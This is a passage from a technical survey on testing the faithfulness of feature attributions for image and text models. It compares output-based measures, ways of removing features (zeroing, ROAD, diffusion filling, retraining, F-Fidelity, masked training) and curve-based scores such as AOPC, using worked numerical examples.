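| Second | 1 | 0.229 | +0.038 | yes |

All three measures based on the model's final output rank the second feature higher. A tester who replaced accuracy with probability would still give a lower score to a correct attribution of the logit.

The other remedy is to change the attribution so that it explains the first class's margin over the second class, its strongest rival. The first feature contributes 2 − √6 ≈ −0.45 to this margin and the second contributes 1, so the new attribution ranks the second feature first, in agreement with the flip. It is also the better explanation for someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another.

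Experiments with language models show how hard it can be to predict a result on one measure from a result on another. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) removed 5% of an input's tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer flipped. One attribution method they tested, Value Zeroing, sets the model's internal representation of each token to zero and measures the effect. They expected no method to beat it on probability changes, but thought this would not necessarily hold for flips. On yes-or-no questions, with a Llama model of eight billion parameters, its flip score was 0.249, compared with 0.229 for random attributions and 0.296 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces changes in the output back through the network. The low score fits their expectation about flips. Their expectation about probabilities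 is less certain, because Value Zeroing measures one token at a time, and the effect of removing many tokens together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

A test can also match the attribution method too closely. Sarpong and Commey describe a test that checks whether the attributions add up to the total change in the model's output. Methods designed to have this property pass trivially. In the example with logits A and B, the scores 3 and 2 add up to the correct total of 5, but so would the incorrect scores 0 and 5. A useful test has to measure the right quantity and be able to detect a wrong attribution.

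If an attribution explains a model's uncertainty, the matching test measures changes in that uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues call their version of this test "feature flipping", which readers can easily mistake for a count of prediction flips.

### Conflicts remain when every test uses the same score

Testers can also get conflicting results when every measure uses the probability of the original class. The four-feature example from Shanklin and colleagues, in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation, is a case of this. If the model has two classes, the same example also gives an entropy change and a flip for each explanation:

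| Top two features, removed | Comprehensiveness | Probability after removal | Entropy change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.611 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.562 | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.199 | yes |

The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The label flips for every explanation, so flips cannot rank them. Entropy change ranks them in the opposite order to comprehensiveness because all three probabilities are below 0.5.

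Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures conflict because each tests a different claim, not because of measurement error. Averaging them would therefore not bring a tester closer to a single true value, and a majority vote would depend on which measures were included.

### Distances between whole distributions

A tester who wants to detect any change in the output can compare all the probabilities at once. The total variation distance is half the sum of their absolute changes:

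TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i(x) − p_i(x′)|

It equals the amount of probability that moves between classes. It is never smaller than the size of the confidence drop, and the two are equal if the original class is the only one to lose probability. With two classes, total variation is simply the confidence drop without its sign. The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

Hellinger = (1/√2) × √( Σ_i ( √p_i(x) − √p_i(x′) )² )

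Both distances range from 0 to 1. KL divergence, measured here from the original output to the altered one, has no upper limit. For the same five removals, the measures are:

| Effect of removal | Confidence drop | Total variation | Hellinger | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction weakened | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.130 |
| Decision reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.389 | 0.626 |
| Third class loses support | 0 | 0.09 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
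| Confidence gained | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.189 | 0.171 |
| Narrow lead overturned | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.174 | 0.141 |

KL divergence is higher when the third class loses support than when the prediction weakens, although only 0.09 of the probability moved in the first case. This is because KL divergence depends on ratios, and the third class's probability fell to a tenth of its original value. Total variation is easier to interpret here. None of the distances shows whether the original class gained or lost probability, so a tester should report them with the confidence drop.

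In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) chose total variation because it gives less weight than KL divergence to shifts between very small probabilities and does not depend on which output comes first. They study explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. In an earlier test, Atanasova and colleagues insert a word into the input and run the model again. They count the new explanation as unfaithful if the predicted class changes and the explanation does not mention the word.

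Siegel and colleagues object that the test treats a change in a class's probability from 49% to 51% as important and a change from 1% to 49% as unimportant. Their examples include two insertions with nearly equal effects. Adding "halal" to a question about where a business restaurant is likely to be lowered the probability of "business sector" from 84.6% to 41.9%, a total variation of 0.43, but the answer stayed the same. Adding "grey" to a sentence about cars lowered the probability of the model's original answer from 91.3% to 49.6%, a total variation of 0.42. This time the answer flipped, so a flip count records only the second effect.

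The examples also include a real case of a reversed decision. Given the text "Two men at a table having drinks", the model assigned a 66.6% probability to the conclusion that two people are drinking. When "two people" became "two insubordinate people", it assigned 68.4% to a contradiction. The confidence drop was 0.65, but entropy changed by only about −0.05.

To use the size of each effect, Siegel and colleagues correlate the total variation with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Copying the whole input into the explanation would pass the older test, but it would not produce a positive correlation, because the explanation would mention important and unimportant words equally often. For the largest Llama 2 model, answering before it explained, the two tests rank the datasets differently:

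| Dataset | Flips where the explanation omits the word (low is better) | Correlation with total variation (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA, common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |

The ECQA explanations look better in the older test because they repeat much of the question and so mention most inserted words, important or not.

The new test differs from the old one in measuring the size of the effect and in comparing important words with unimportant ones, so this reversal may not be due to total variation alone. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, separated the two changes by keeping the correlation but replacing total variation with flips. Across 75 models, the flip-based correlation accounted for 92% of the variance in the correlation based on total variation, while the older test accounted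 for 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing important words with unimportant ones.

Flips worked well as a substitute partly because large effects were rare. Most insertions barely changed the probabilities, and on one dataset only 1.4% of insertions changed a large Qwen model's predicted class. The 92% also describes agreement between overall scores, each for one combination of model, dataset and prompt. Flips can still miss an effect on a single prediction, as they do with "halal".

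Whole-distribution distances have their own weakness, because any disturbance raises them. Huang and Chan randomly masked tokens, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be masked. They measured the Hellinger distance between the original and altered outputs and divided it by the distance that a blank input produced. In a version that held the model's attention weights fixed, random attributions scored 1.031 on film-review sentences with a Mistral model, higher than six of the eight real methods. A score above 1 means the partly masked text moved the output further than the blank input did.

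ReAGent, a method that replaces words with the help of a second language model, had the highest score on the Hellinger distance test, 1.262. In the flip test on the same dataset and model, it scored 0.286, slightly below the 0.290 for random attributions. The two tests also remove tokens differently, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a large Hellinger distance is poor evidence for an explanation when random attributions can also produce one.

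### A hard and a soft score from one experiment

Label changes and probability drops can also answer different questions about the same experiment. In Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, a language model first writes out its reasoning on a multiple-choice question. The experimenters then take one sentence of the reasoning at a time and retrain the model briefly to make that sentence less likely, a technique called unlearning. The retrained model M⁽ⁱ⁾ answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning. If y is the original answer and M the original model, the two scores are:

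hard score = 1 if unlearning any step changes the answer, otherwise 0

soft score for step i = p(y | M) − p(y | M⁽ⁱ⁾)

The soft score is the usual confidence drop, except that the experimenters alter the model instead of the input. Tutek and colleagues use the hard score to judge whether the reasoning as a whole is faithful, and the soft score to find the steps that matter most. They define the soft score as between 0 and 1, but it can be negative. In one four-step example, unlearning three steps lowered the probability of the original answer and unlearning the other raised it, a difference the hard score would not show.

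Across four models and four datasets, unlearning changed the model's answer on between 22% and 71% of the questions. Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Treating them as a lower bound assumes that the answers changed because the model lost the targeted reasoning, not because unlearning accidentally damaged something else.

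Their control experiment allows a rough estimate of how often accidental flips would produce a hard score of 1. Unlearning a step changed between 0.5% and 5.2% of the answers to other questions from the same dataset, depending on the model and dataset. The reasoning had about five steps on average, and a flip at any step gives a hard score of 1. If accidental flips were independent, a rate of 5.2% per step would produce a hard score of 1 on about 23% of questions. The observed figure was 45% for that combination, a Mistral model answering questions about sports. For the combination with an accidental rate of 0.5%, the same calculation gives 2.5%, while the observed figure was 39%.

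Accidental damage is therefore a minor concern for some results but a serious one for the sports questions. Tutek and colleagues note that the sports questions draw on much of the same knowledge, so some changed answers in the control may be legitimate effects of the unlearning. The calculation also shows that hard scores are difficult to compare between short and long reasoning, since every additional step is another chance for a flip.

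### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the reader wants to learn from the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a refused loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the late payment and the recent applications.

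That notice might not help an applicant who wants to know what to correct. Suppose the log-odds are 3.5 above the lender's limit. Reducing the use of credit would lower them by 4 and reverse the refusal, while correcting either of the named factors alone would not. Testing whether each correction alone flips the decision would expose the problem. The tester should also correct factors in pairs, because either of two factors may be enough to trigger the same penalty.

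For common questions, suitable measures are:

| Question | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the displayed confidence depends on these features? | Confidence drop, as a probability | Average starting confidence |
| How much evidence for the class did the explanation find? | Fall in log-odds | Median as well as mean |
| Are these features enough to support the prediction? | Sufficiency | Sufficiency of random features |
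| Would the decision change without these features? | Flip rate at a fixed number of features | Average drop where the label stayed the same |
| How few features must go before the decision changes? | Flip fraction | Number of features, and share of inputs that never flip |
| Why this class and not its closest rival? | Fall in the margin between the two | Name of the rival class |
| Which features make the model certain or uncertain? | Entropy change, with an attribution of entropy | Confidence drop, to detect a reversed decision |
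| Did removal change the output in any way? | Total variation | Confidence drop, for the direction |
| Are the attribution values themselves accurate? | Infidelity, on the scale the attribution explains | The disturbances used |

Testers should choose the main measure before they see the results, because with this many measures almost any attribution method could come first on one of them. The others are still worth reporting. If the measures disagree, testers can usually find out why by examining a few individual predictions from each side of the disagreement.

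## Choosing how to remove features

Whichever measure a tester chooses, the result depends on what replaces the removed features. Most models accept only complete inputs, so the tester has to put something in their place. The altered input may be unlike the training data (out of distribution), and the tester can't use a single measurement to separate the effect of the unusual input from the effect of the missing evidence.

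Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then tested it with randomly chosen pixels set to zero. Accuracy fell from 73.2% on intact photographs to 56.7% with 5% of the pixels zeroed and 41.8% with 10% zeroed. A copy of the network given some extra training on photographs with randomly zeroed pixels still reached 73.0% with 10% zeroed. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for the task, and the original network probably failed because it had not been trained on photographs with missing pixels.

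### How strange inputs distort each measure

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Setting part of an image to zero turns that part black, which can strengthen the evidence for a black cat instead of removing it. The invented figures below add a third class, dogs. The model initially assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct class and 0.15 and 0.05 to the other two. The tester blackens patches of carpet that the model does not use, so an undistorted test would record no change.

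| Photograph | Output after removal | Confidence drop | Entropy change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog 0.45, black cat 0.35, white cat 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.436 | no |
| White cat | white cat 0.03, black cat 0.95, dog 0.02 | 0.77 | −0.381 | yes |
| Black cat | black cat 0.95, white cat 0.04, dog 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.389 | no |

The confidence drop is large for the dog and the white cat, although the carpet was irrelevant. Entropy rises when the holes spread the model's probability across more classes and falls when they resemble a class it was trained on. The only flip is to "black cat", the class this model would assign to an all-black image. As the tester blackens more of each photograph, more predictions will flip to that class whichever explanation is being tested, while predictions for photographs of black cats may never flip.

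Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, add that a network may treat a zeroed region as an extra object. They link this to fluctuations in the network's probabilities as the region grows.

Removing random features in the same way helps to correct for these effects. *ICE* (2026) argues that such a baseline cancels them, because strange inputs degrade any prediction, not only those that rely on the highlighted words. But this works only if removing the random features makes the input equally strange. Suppose an explanation selects one compact block of pixels, and removing it lowers confidence in the class by 0.15 through lost evidence and 0.05 through strangeness. Removing the same number of scattered random pixels might lose no evidence but lower confidence by 0.20 through strangeness, which would make the explanation look no better than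 chance. A random block of the same shape would be a fairer baseline.

### Simple replacements

The cheapest removal methods need only one model run per altered input.

| Method | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text, or fewer pieces of an image | The remaining words can form a new phrase, as when "not bad" becomes "bad" |
| Zero | Black pixels, or a zero in a table | Zero can have a meaning of its own, such as no income |
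| Mean value | The average colour or column value | The combination can be impossible, such as a child with an average adult's income |
| Mask token | A placeholder word | The placeholder means little to a model that never trained with it |
| Blur | A smoothed region | Coarse shapes and colours survive |
| Noise | Random values | The texture is unnatural, and results vary between draws |

Deletion and filling can give different results for the same features. *READ* (2026), a study of attributions for video models, therefore uses both. One version of its test replaces the removed regions with the clip's average, which keeps the input at its original length. The other version passes only the remaining pieces to the model.

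Researchers disagree about when mask tokens are a suitable way to remove words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) describes masking as suitable for models such as BERT, which learn to fill in masked words, but not for those such as GPT-2, which learn to predict the next word. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, doubt that it suits BERT-type models either. These models usually train with 12% or 15% of the words masked, whereas a removal test may mask up to 100%. They can also lose the ability to handle mask tokens when they are later trained on a task such as sentiment classification, because the training text normally contains none.

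For methods such as integrated gradients, the replacement should also match the attribution's baseline. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, warn that replacing features with values other than the baseline can bias the test. For example, if a score is the sum of two features with values 6 and 5, their correct attributions relative to a baseline of zero are also 6 and 5. Replacing each feature with its average, say 5 for the first and 1 for the second, lowers the score by 1 and 4 respectively, so a correct ranking fails the test. If the baseline is unrealistic, such as a black image, the tester can choose a more realistic one, recompute the attributions with it and use the same values for removal.

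### Holes that reveal the class

Even when a model has adapted to holes, their position can reveal the answer. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where the model must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, which still identifies the class.

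Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces the entropy of B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how well any classifier can do on the altered images. The test should measure only I(x′; C | M), the class information in the pixel values. I(C; M) is the class information in the mask's shape. I(C; M | x′) is the class information the mask adds once the altered image is known, and it is zero when the filling makes the hole obvious.

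In the left-or-right task, with equally common classes and a perfect attribution, the pixel values contribute no information about the class and the mask contributes ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A classifier trained on the altered images can therefore be right every time, and someone using the test would conclude that the object didn't matter. Rong and colleagues also trained a classifier on masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and found that the leak was significant there too.

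The leak is most harmful when the tester retrains the model on altered inputs, because the new model can learn to use the shape of the removed regions to make predictions. It can also affect a fixed model. If an attribution follows the outline of a bird exactly, blacking out the bird leaves a bird-shaped silhouette that the model can still recognize.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the missing pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all of them together. For a row of four pixels with the values 10, missing, missing and 40, and equal weights, the missing values become 20 and 30. ROAD then adds a little noise, because a perfectly smooth patch would be easy to detect.

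In a comparison of three versions of integrated gradients, the older test with retraining ranked the SmoothGrad version, which averages over noisy copies of the input, last when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD, which needs no retraining, ranked it best in both orders. ROAD took 43 seconds, compared with 100 minutes for retraining.

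This is a large saving, but interpolation can also restore the evidence the tester wants to remove. If the top-ranked pixels are scattered, interpolation can reconstruct them almost exactly from their neighbours. A finely detailed attribution can then score worse than one that marks whole blocks, even if both identify the right areas.

### Generating a realistic filling

A generative model can fill large holes with realistic content, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. Given the ears and tail of a cat, for example, it may well draw the rest of the cat. Zhu and colleagues designed their test, FUD, to prevent this. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images in many small steps.

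1. Keep the top-ranked pixels and fill the rest of the image with noise.
2. Move the noisy part towards a realistic image, copying the original values of the kept pixels back in after every step.
3. In the last 5% of the steps, also push the new pixels away from the class under test.
4. Run the classifier on the finished image and record the probability of that class.
5. Repeat with fewer pixels kept.

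In the late steps, the direction of movement is

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

where P(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model and P(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the class y. Zhu and colleagues leave out the second term at first because the classifier's gradients are unreliable on an image that is still mostly noise. A higher score is better, since it means that the kept pixels sustained the prediction for longer.

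They tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with eleven attribution methods and two classifiers. To check whether the fillings were realistic, they used an automatic detector of unusual inputs. The table gives the probability that the detector rates an altered image as more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 means the detector cannot tell them apart.

| Removal method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
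| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect, though they could still be distinguished from normal ones. On ResNet-50, ROAD's images were almost as hard to detect and took far less computation to produce. FUD took about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps, and it needs a good generative model for the type of data.

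Zhu and colleagues also show that confidence falls more smoothly under FUD. They measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every removal lowers the probability and near 0 when there is no trend. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, τ rose from 0.22 with ordinary removal to 0.69 with FUD. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filling, because FUD removes the low-ranked pixels first, while an ordinary deletion test starts with the top-ranked ones. FUD also pushes the filled area away from the class, and that area grows at each stage, so part of the smooth decline may be built into the method.

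The choice of filling greatly changed the ranking of attribution methods. Iterative search attribution came first of the eleven on the ordinary insertion test but tenth on FUD, while integrated gradients rose from seventh to third. Iterative search attribution is one of Zhu's own methods, so the authors were not simply favouring their own work. But no correct ranking exists for these classifiers, and more realistic images do not prove that the new order is right. Cai and colleagues object to generative filling in general because the tester no longer has precise control over what enters the image.

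### Rewriting, adversarial values and soft removal

In text, a language model can rewrite the top-ranked words so that the sentence stays fluent but supports a different class. For example, "a worthy entry" might become "a dull entry". Such counterfactuals suit text generators, which rarely train on sentences with missing words. However, generating each one requires running a second model, and the new words also affect the prediction. "Dull" counts against a film, so the confidence drop measures the effect of replacing "worthy" with "dull" rather than the effect of only removing "worthy".

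For images, Nieradzik and colleagues use adversarial changes, small adjustments calculated from the model's gradients to push the model towards a wrong answer. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) applies the same idea to images, audio and recordings of brain activity. It computes an adversarial copy of the whole input, then transfers values from that copy only to the selected features.

They compared this method with zeroing and with ROAD-style interpolation in six settings. Adversarial replacement never gave the same best attribution method as either of the others, while zeroing and interpolation gave the same one in four settings. A tester who uses only one removal method can therefore easily mistake the effect of that method for a difference between explanations.

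Hsieh and colleagues favour adversarial replacement partly because, in a check with random attributions, it generally produced the smallest gap between removing the top-ranked features first and removing the bottom-ranked features first. But the top and bottom of a random ranking are both random sets of features, so the expected gap is zero for every replacement method. A larger gap in one experiment suggests noisier results, not bias. Adversarial values also leave most of the evidence in place. Like c-Eval, they suit attributions of sensitivity better than attributions of contribution.

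For text, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed soft removal, which uses all the scores and needs no cut-off. It randomly sets elements of each word's vector to zero, with a probability equal to the word's attribution on a scale from 0 to 1. If "worthy" scores 0.62 and "entry" scores 0.06, and each vector has 100 elements, "worthy" loses about 62 of them and "entry" about 6. The companion test keeps elements with those probabilities.

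Soft removal still produces strange inputs, because the model has probably never trained on half-erased word vectors. It also removes more information when an attribution method gives generally higher scores, which can raise the result even if the method ranks features no better. To compare methods fairly, the tester should rescale their scores so that each removes the same expected share of the input, then average over several random draws.

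### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which adapts the model to inputs with missing features. The tester computes attributions for all the training and test inputs, removes the top-ranked share of each input's features and trains a new model on the altered data. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, this counts in favour of the attribution method. Each combination of attribution method and removal level needs its own model. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random removal.

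Madsen and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a model relies on "worthy" and ignores "superb", although the two words often occur together. A correct attribution ranks "worthy" first. After "worthy" is removed, the retrained model can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution scores poorly under ROAR.

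Cai and colleagues identify another cause of poor ROAR scores, which they call the Sign issue. When features are removed from the highest score down, those with large negative scores are removed last. A feature can have a negative score for a class because it supports another class more strongly, yet still help a newly trained model recognise the first class. In their photograph of a kite, parts of the kite had negative scores and remained visible after 90% of the features were removed.

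They again found that three gradient-based methods did worse than random on three image datasets. They then reversed the test by training on only the top-ranked features, and integrated gradients came first on all three datasets. To stay closer to the original model, they also tried retraining only its final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this was 100 times as fast as full retraining.

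The new tests are more practical, but the argument for them is partly circular. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to perform best, and they treat the fact that it did as support for the tests. But on a Swin transformer, a larger image model, integrated gradients did hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest two plausible causes in the attribution method, but a fault in the test would be hard to rule out.

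### Fine-tuning on random holes: F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity changes the model much less than ROAR does, and the change does not depend on any attribution.

1. Copy the model and train the copy further on inputs with up to 10% of their features removed at random.
2. Take the top-ranked features and remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
3. Average the fall in accuracy over 50 random draws.

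For an image of 1,024 pixels, the limit is 102, so an explanation of 100 pixels loses 50, while one of 500 loses 102 instead of 250. A companion test removes low-ranked features under the same limit. One copy of the model works for every attribution method, and because the training holes are random, it can't learn to associate their position with a class.

Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so they knew how the versions should rank. The figures below are rank correlations for removing top-ranked features, where −1 means the test recovered the known order and 1 means it reversed it. "Partial removal" takes out a random part of the explanation, as F-Fidelity does, but uses the original model.

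| Data and attribution method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST-2 film reviews, integrated gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image, ordinary removal and ROAR nearly reversed the known order on CIFAR-100. F-Fidelity did much better, though not perfectly. In the other image results, removing fewer features fixed the problem without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped on boiler sensor readings. In the companion test on that data, where 1 is ideal, the correlation was 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.53 for partial removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

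Ordinary removal already worked on the film reviews, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that stay accurate under random masking. One of their two film-review models stayed accurate, falling only from 82.5% to 79.8% with 10% of the words masked. The other fell from 80.9% to 73.3%, so it is risky to assume that all text models are robust. These results don't cover the heavier masking that many text tests use.

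The 10% limit keeps the inputs familiar, but removing a tenth of the input from outside the explanation does not show that the explanation alone is enough to support the prediction. The limit also makes scores for different explanation sizes hard to compare, because a larger explanation includes weaker features and the same number of removals is spread across all of its features. Zheng and colleagues make use of this effect. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, including a correct ranking, the score rises until the explanation covers the most influential group of features and eventually falls, so the turning point can indicate how large that group is.

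The fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the original. Its accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images was almost unchanged, at 73.1%, but two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues found that training with larger holes made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions. Testers who use F-Fidelity should report that agreement.

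### Models that train with missing features

Madsen and colleagues train the model to handle masked words before anyone uses it, so testers can examine the same model that users receive instead of a copy. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch of training examples intact. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words.

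Some evaluators also test whether the masked inputs are familiar to the model by comparing its internal activations on texts masked according to an explanation with those on randomly masked texts. A low p-value suggests that the inputs may be unfamiliar, but a high one does not prove that they are familiar. The evaluators then mask the top-ranked words, for example 10% at a time, and recompute the attributions after each round. Recomputing prevents repeated evidence from hiding a word's importance, but the result describes the attribution method over a series of inputs, not the single explanation that a user saw.

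Madsen and colleagues applied the procedure to versions of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with nine attribution methods. The methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful. The training can therefore improve both the test and the explanations, but it does not help someone who has to assess an existing model without retraining it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Madsen co-wrote, extends the idea to the whole of a model's training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked words in texts where anywhere from none to all of the words are masked. A mask is therefore a normal input that means "no information here". This is a good reply to the general complaint that removal tests give a model inputs unlike those it trained on. It also makes the meaning of removal clear, because a model that has learned this task well should base its prediction on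 the visible words alone, allowing for everything that might fill the gap.

However, random masking in training does not cover every case equally. Suppose a 200-word review contains five words that express an opinion. If each word has a 10% chance of being masked in training, all five are masked together once in 100,000 times. But if an explanation ranks those five highest, a tester who masks the top 10% of words always removes all five. It is therefore worth checking texts masked according to the explanation, as Madsen and colleagues do, even when the model was trained with masks.

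### Practical rules and warning signs

1. Before testing any explanation, remove random features at every level the test will use and record the accuracy. If it falls steeply, remove less or choose another method.
2. Prefer a replacement that the model met in training. If there is none, start with ROAD for images and compare it with the attribution's own baseline.
3. Count how many flips go to the class that the model predicts for a fully masked input.
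4. Give the random baseline holes of the same size and shape as those of the explanation.
5. Repeat the test with a second removal method that works differently, and report both results. If the best explanation changes, the test has not found a clear winner.
6. If the test retrains or fine-tunes the model, report how often its predictions on intact inputs agree with those of the original.

Some patterns in the results suggest that the removal method is at fault:

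| Warning sign | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Random removal has almost as much effect as removing the top-ranked features | Strange inputs, or a poor explanation |
| Most flips go to the class predicted for a blank input | The model is responding to the filling |
| The probability repeatedly rises and falls during removal | Unstable responses to holes, or features that count against the class |
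| Removing a large share has almost no effect | The filling restores the evidence, or the input repeats it |
| After retraining, removing top-ranked features does less harm than random removal | Leakage through the mask, repeated evidence, or features with negative scores left in place |

Looking at about twenty altered inputs before running the full test is a quick way to catch some of these problems, especially fillings that restore the object and silhouettes that reveal it.

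## Turning single measurements into a comparable score

A confidence drop depends on how many features the tester removes. Some testers remove a fixed number, while others, according to DFKI's catalogue, remove features until their attributions reach a set total. The cut-off alone can decide which attribution method wins. One experiment in *ICE* kept only the top-ranked words of German texts and tested whether they supported GPT-2's predictions better than random words did. With 10% of the words kept, a gradient ranking won 54.5% of the comparisons and an attention ranking won 47.2%. With 50% kept, the gradient ranking won 42.0% and the attention ranking won 66.6%. Averaging over many cut-offs removes the need to justify a single one.

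### The perturbation curve and its area

A perturbation curve plots the model's output against the number of features removed. For an input with N features, let x^(k) be the input without its k top-ranked features. The area over the perturbation curve is the average confidence drop:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_{k=1}^{N} [ p_c(x) − p_c(x^(k)) ]

Suppose a two-class model gives a blank input a probability of 0.20, and five features add 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0 to it, for a total of 0.94. Ranking A lists the features in that order. Ranking B lists the second feature first, then the third, first, fifth and fourth.

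| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop, A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.636 |
| Confidence drop, B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.528 |
| Entropy change, A | 0.463 | 0.414 | 0.324 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.350 |
| Entropy change, B | 0.346 | 0.426 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.273 | 0.339 |
| Label changed, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
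| Label changed, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The AOPC is 0.636 for A and 0.528 for B, so A is the better ranking. The entropy curve barely separates them, because entropy falls again as the probability drops further below 0.5. Averaging the label rows over many inputs gives the flip rate at each step, and the area under the flip-rate curve is Sun's label-based comprehensiveness.

When testers remove the lowest-ranked features first, a lower AOPC is better, and it is 0.252 for A and 0.360 for B. In this example both removal orders must rank A and B the same way, because the features act independently and the two areas always add up to 0.888. The rankings can differ only when features interact.

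The deletion area is the average probability as features are removed, top-ranked first. For A it is 0.94 − 0.636 = 0.304, and lower is better. The insertion area is the average probability as features are restored to the blank input, again top-ranked first. For A, the probability rises through 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.94, so the area is 0.836, and higher is better. Removing the lowest-ranked features first passes through the same inputs in reverse, but its average is only 0.688 because it includes the blank input and leaves out the full one. The trapezoidal rule, which averages neighbouring points, gives 0.762 for both. The choice of averaging method hardly matters with hundreds of features, but with five it can change a result more than the choice of ranking does.

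A steep fall on the top-first curve may mean only that the model reacts badly to altered inputs. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, saw class probabilities fall from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, regardless of which features they altered. In such cases the curve falls about equally fast in both removal orders. The degradation score therefore measures the gap between the curves:

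degradation score = (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} [ p_c(lowest k removed) − p_c(top k removed) ]

Here m is the number of steps. The score is 0.384 for A and 0.168 for B. A random ranking has an expected score of 0 under any removal method.

### What the average hides

Two very different curves can have the same area. In this example both start at a probability of 0.90 and end with the same blank input:

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AOPC |
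|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Ranking D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

C's first feature is enough to reverse the decision. The probability then recovers, perhaps because C gives too high a rank to features that count against the class. D lowers the probability at once and keeps it low, but the label never changes. Someone who wants a short explanation would probably prefer C, and a measure that gives early steps more weight would also score C higher. Publishing the curve alongside its area lets readers see the difference.

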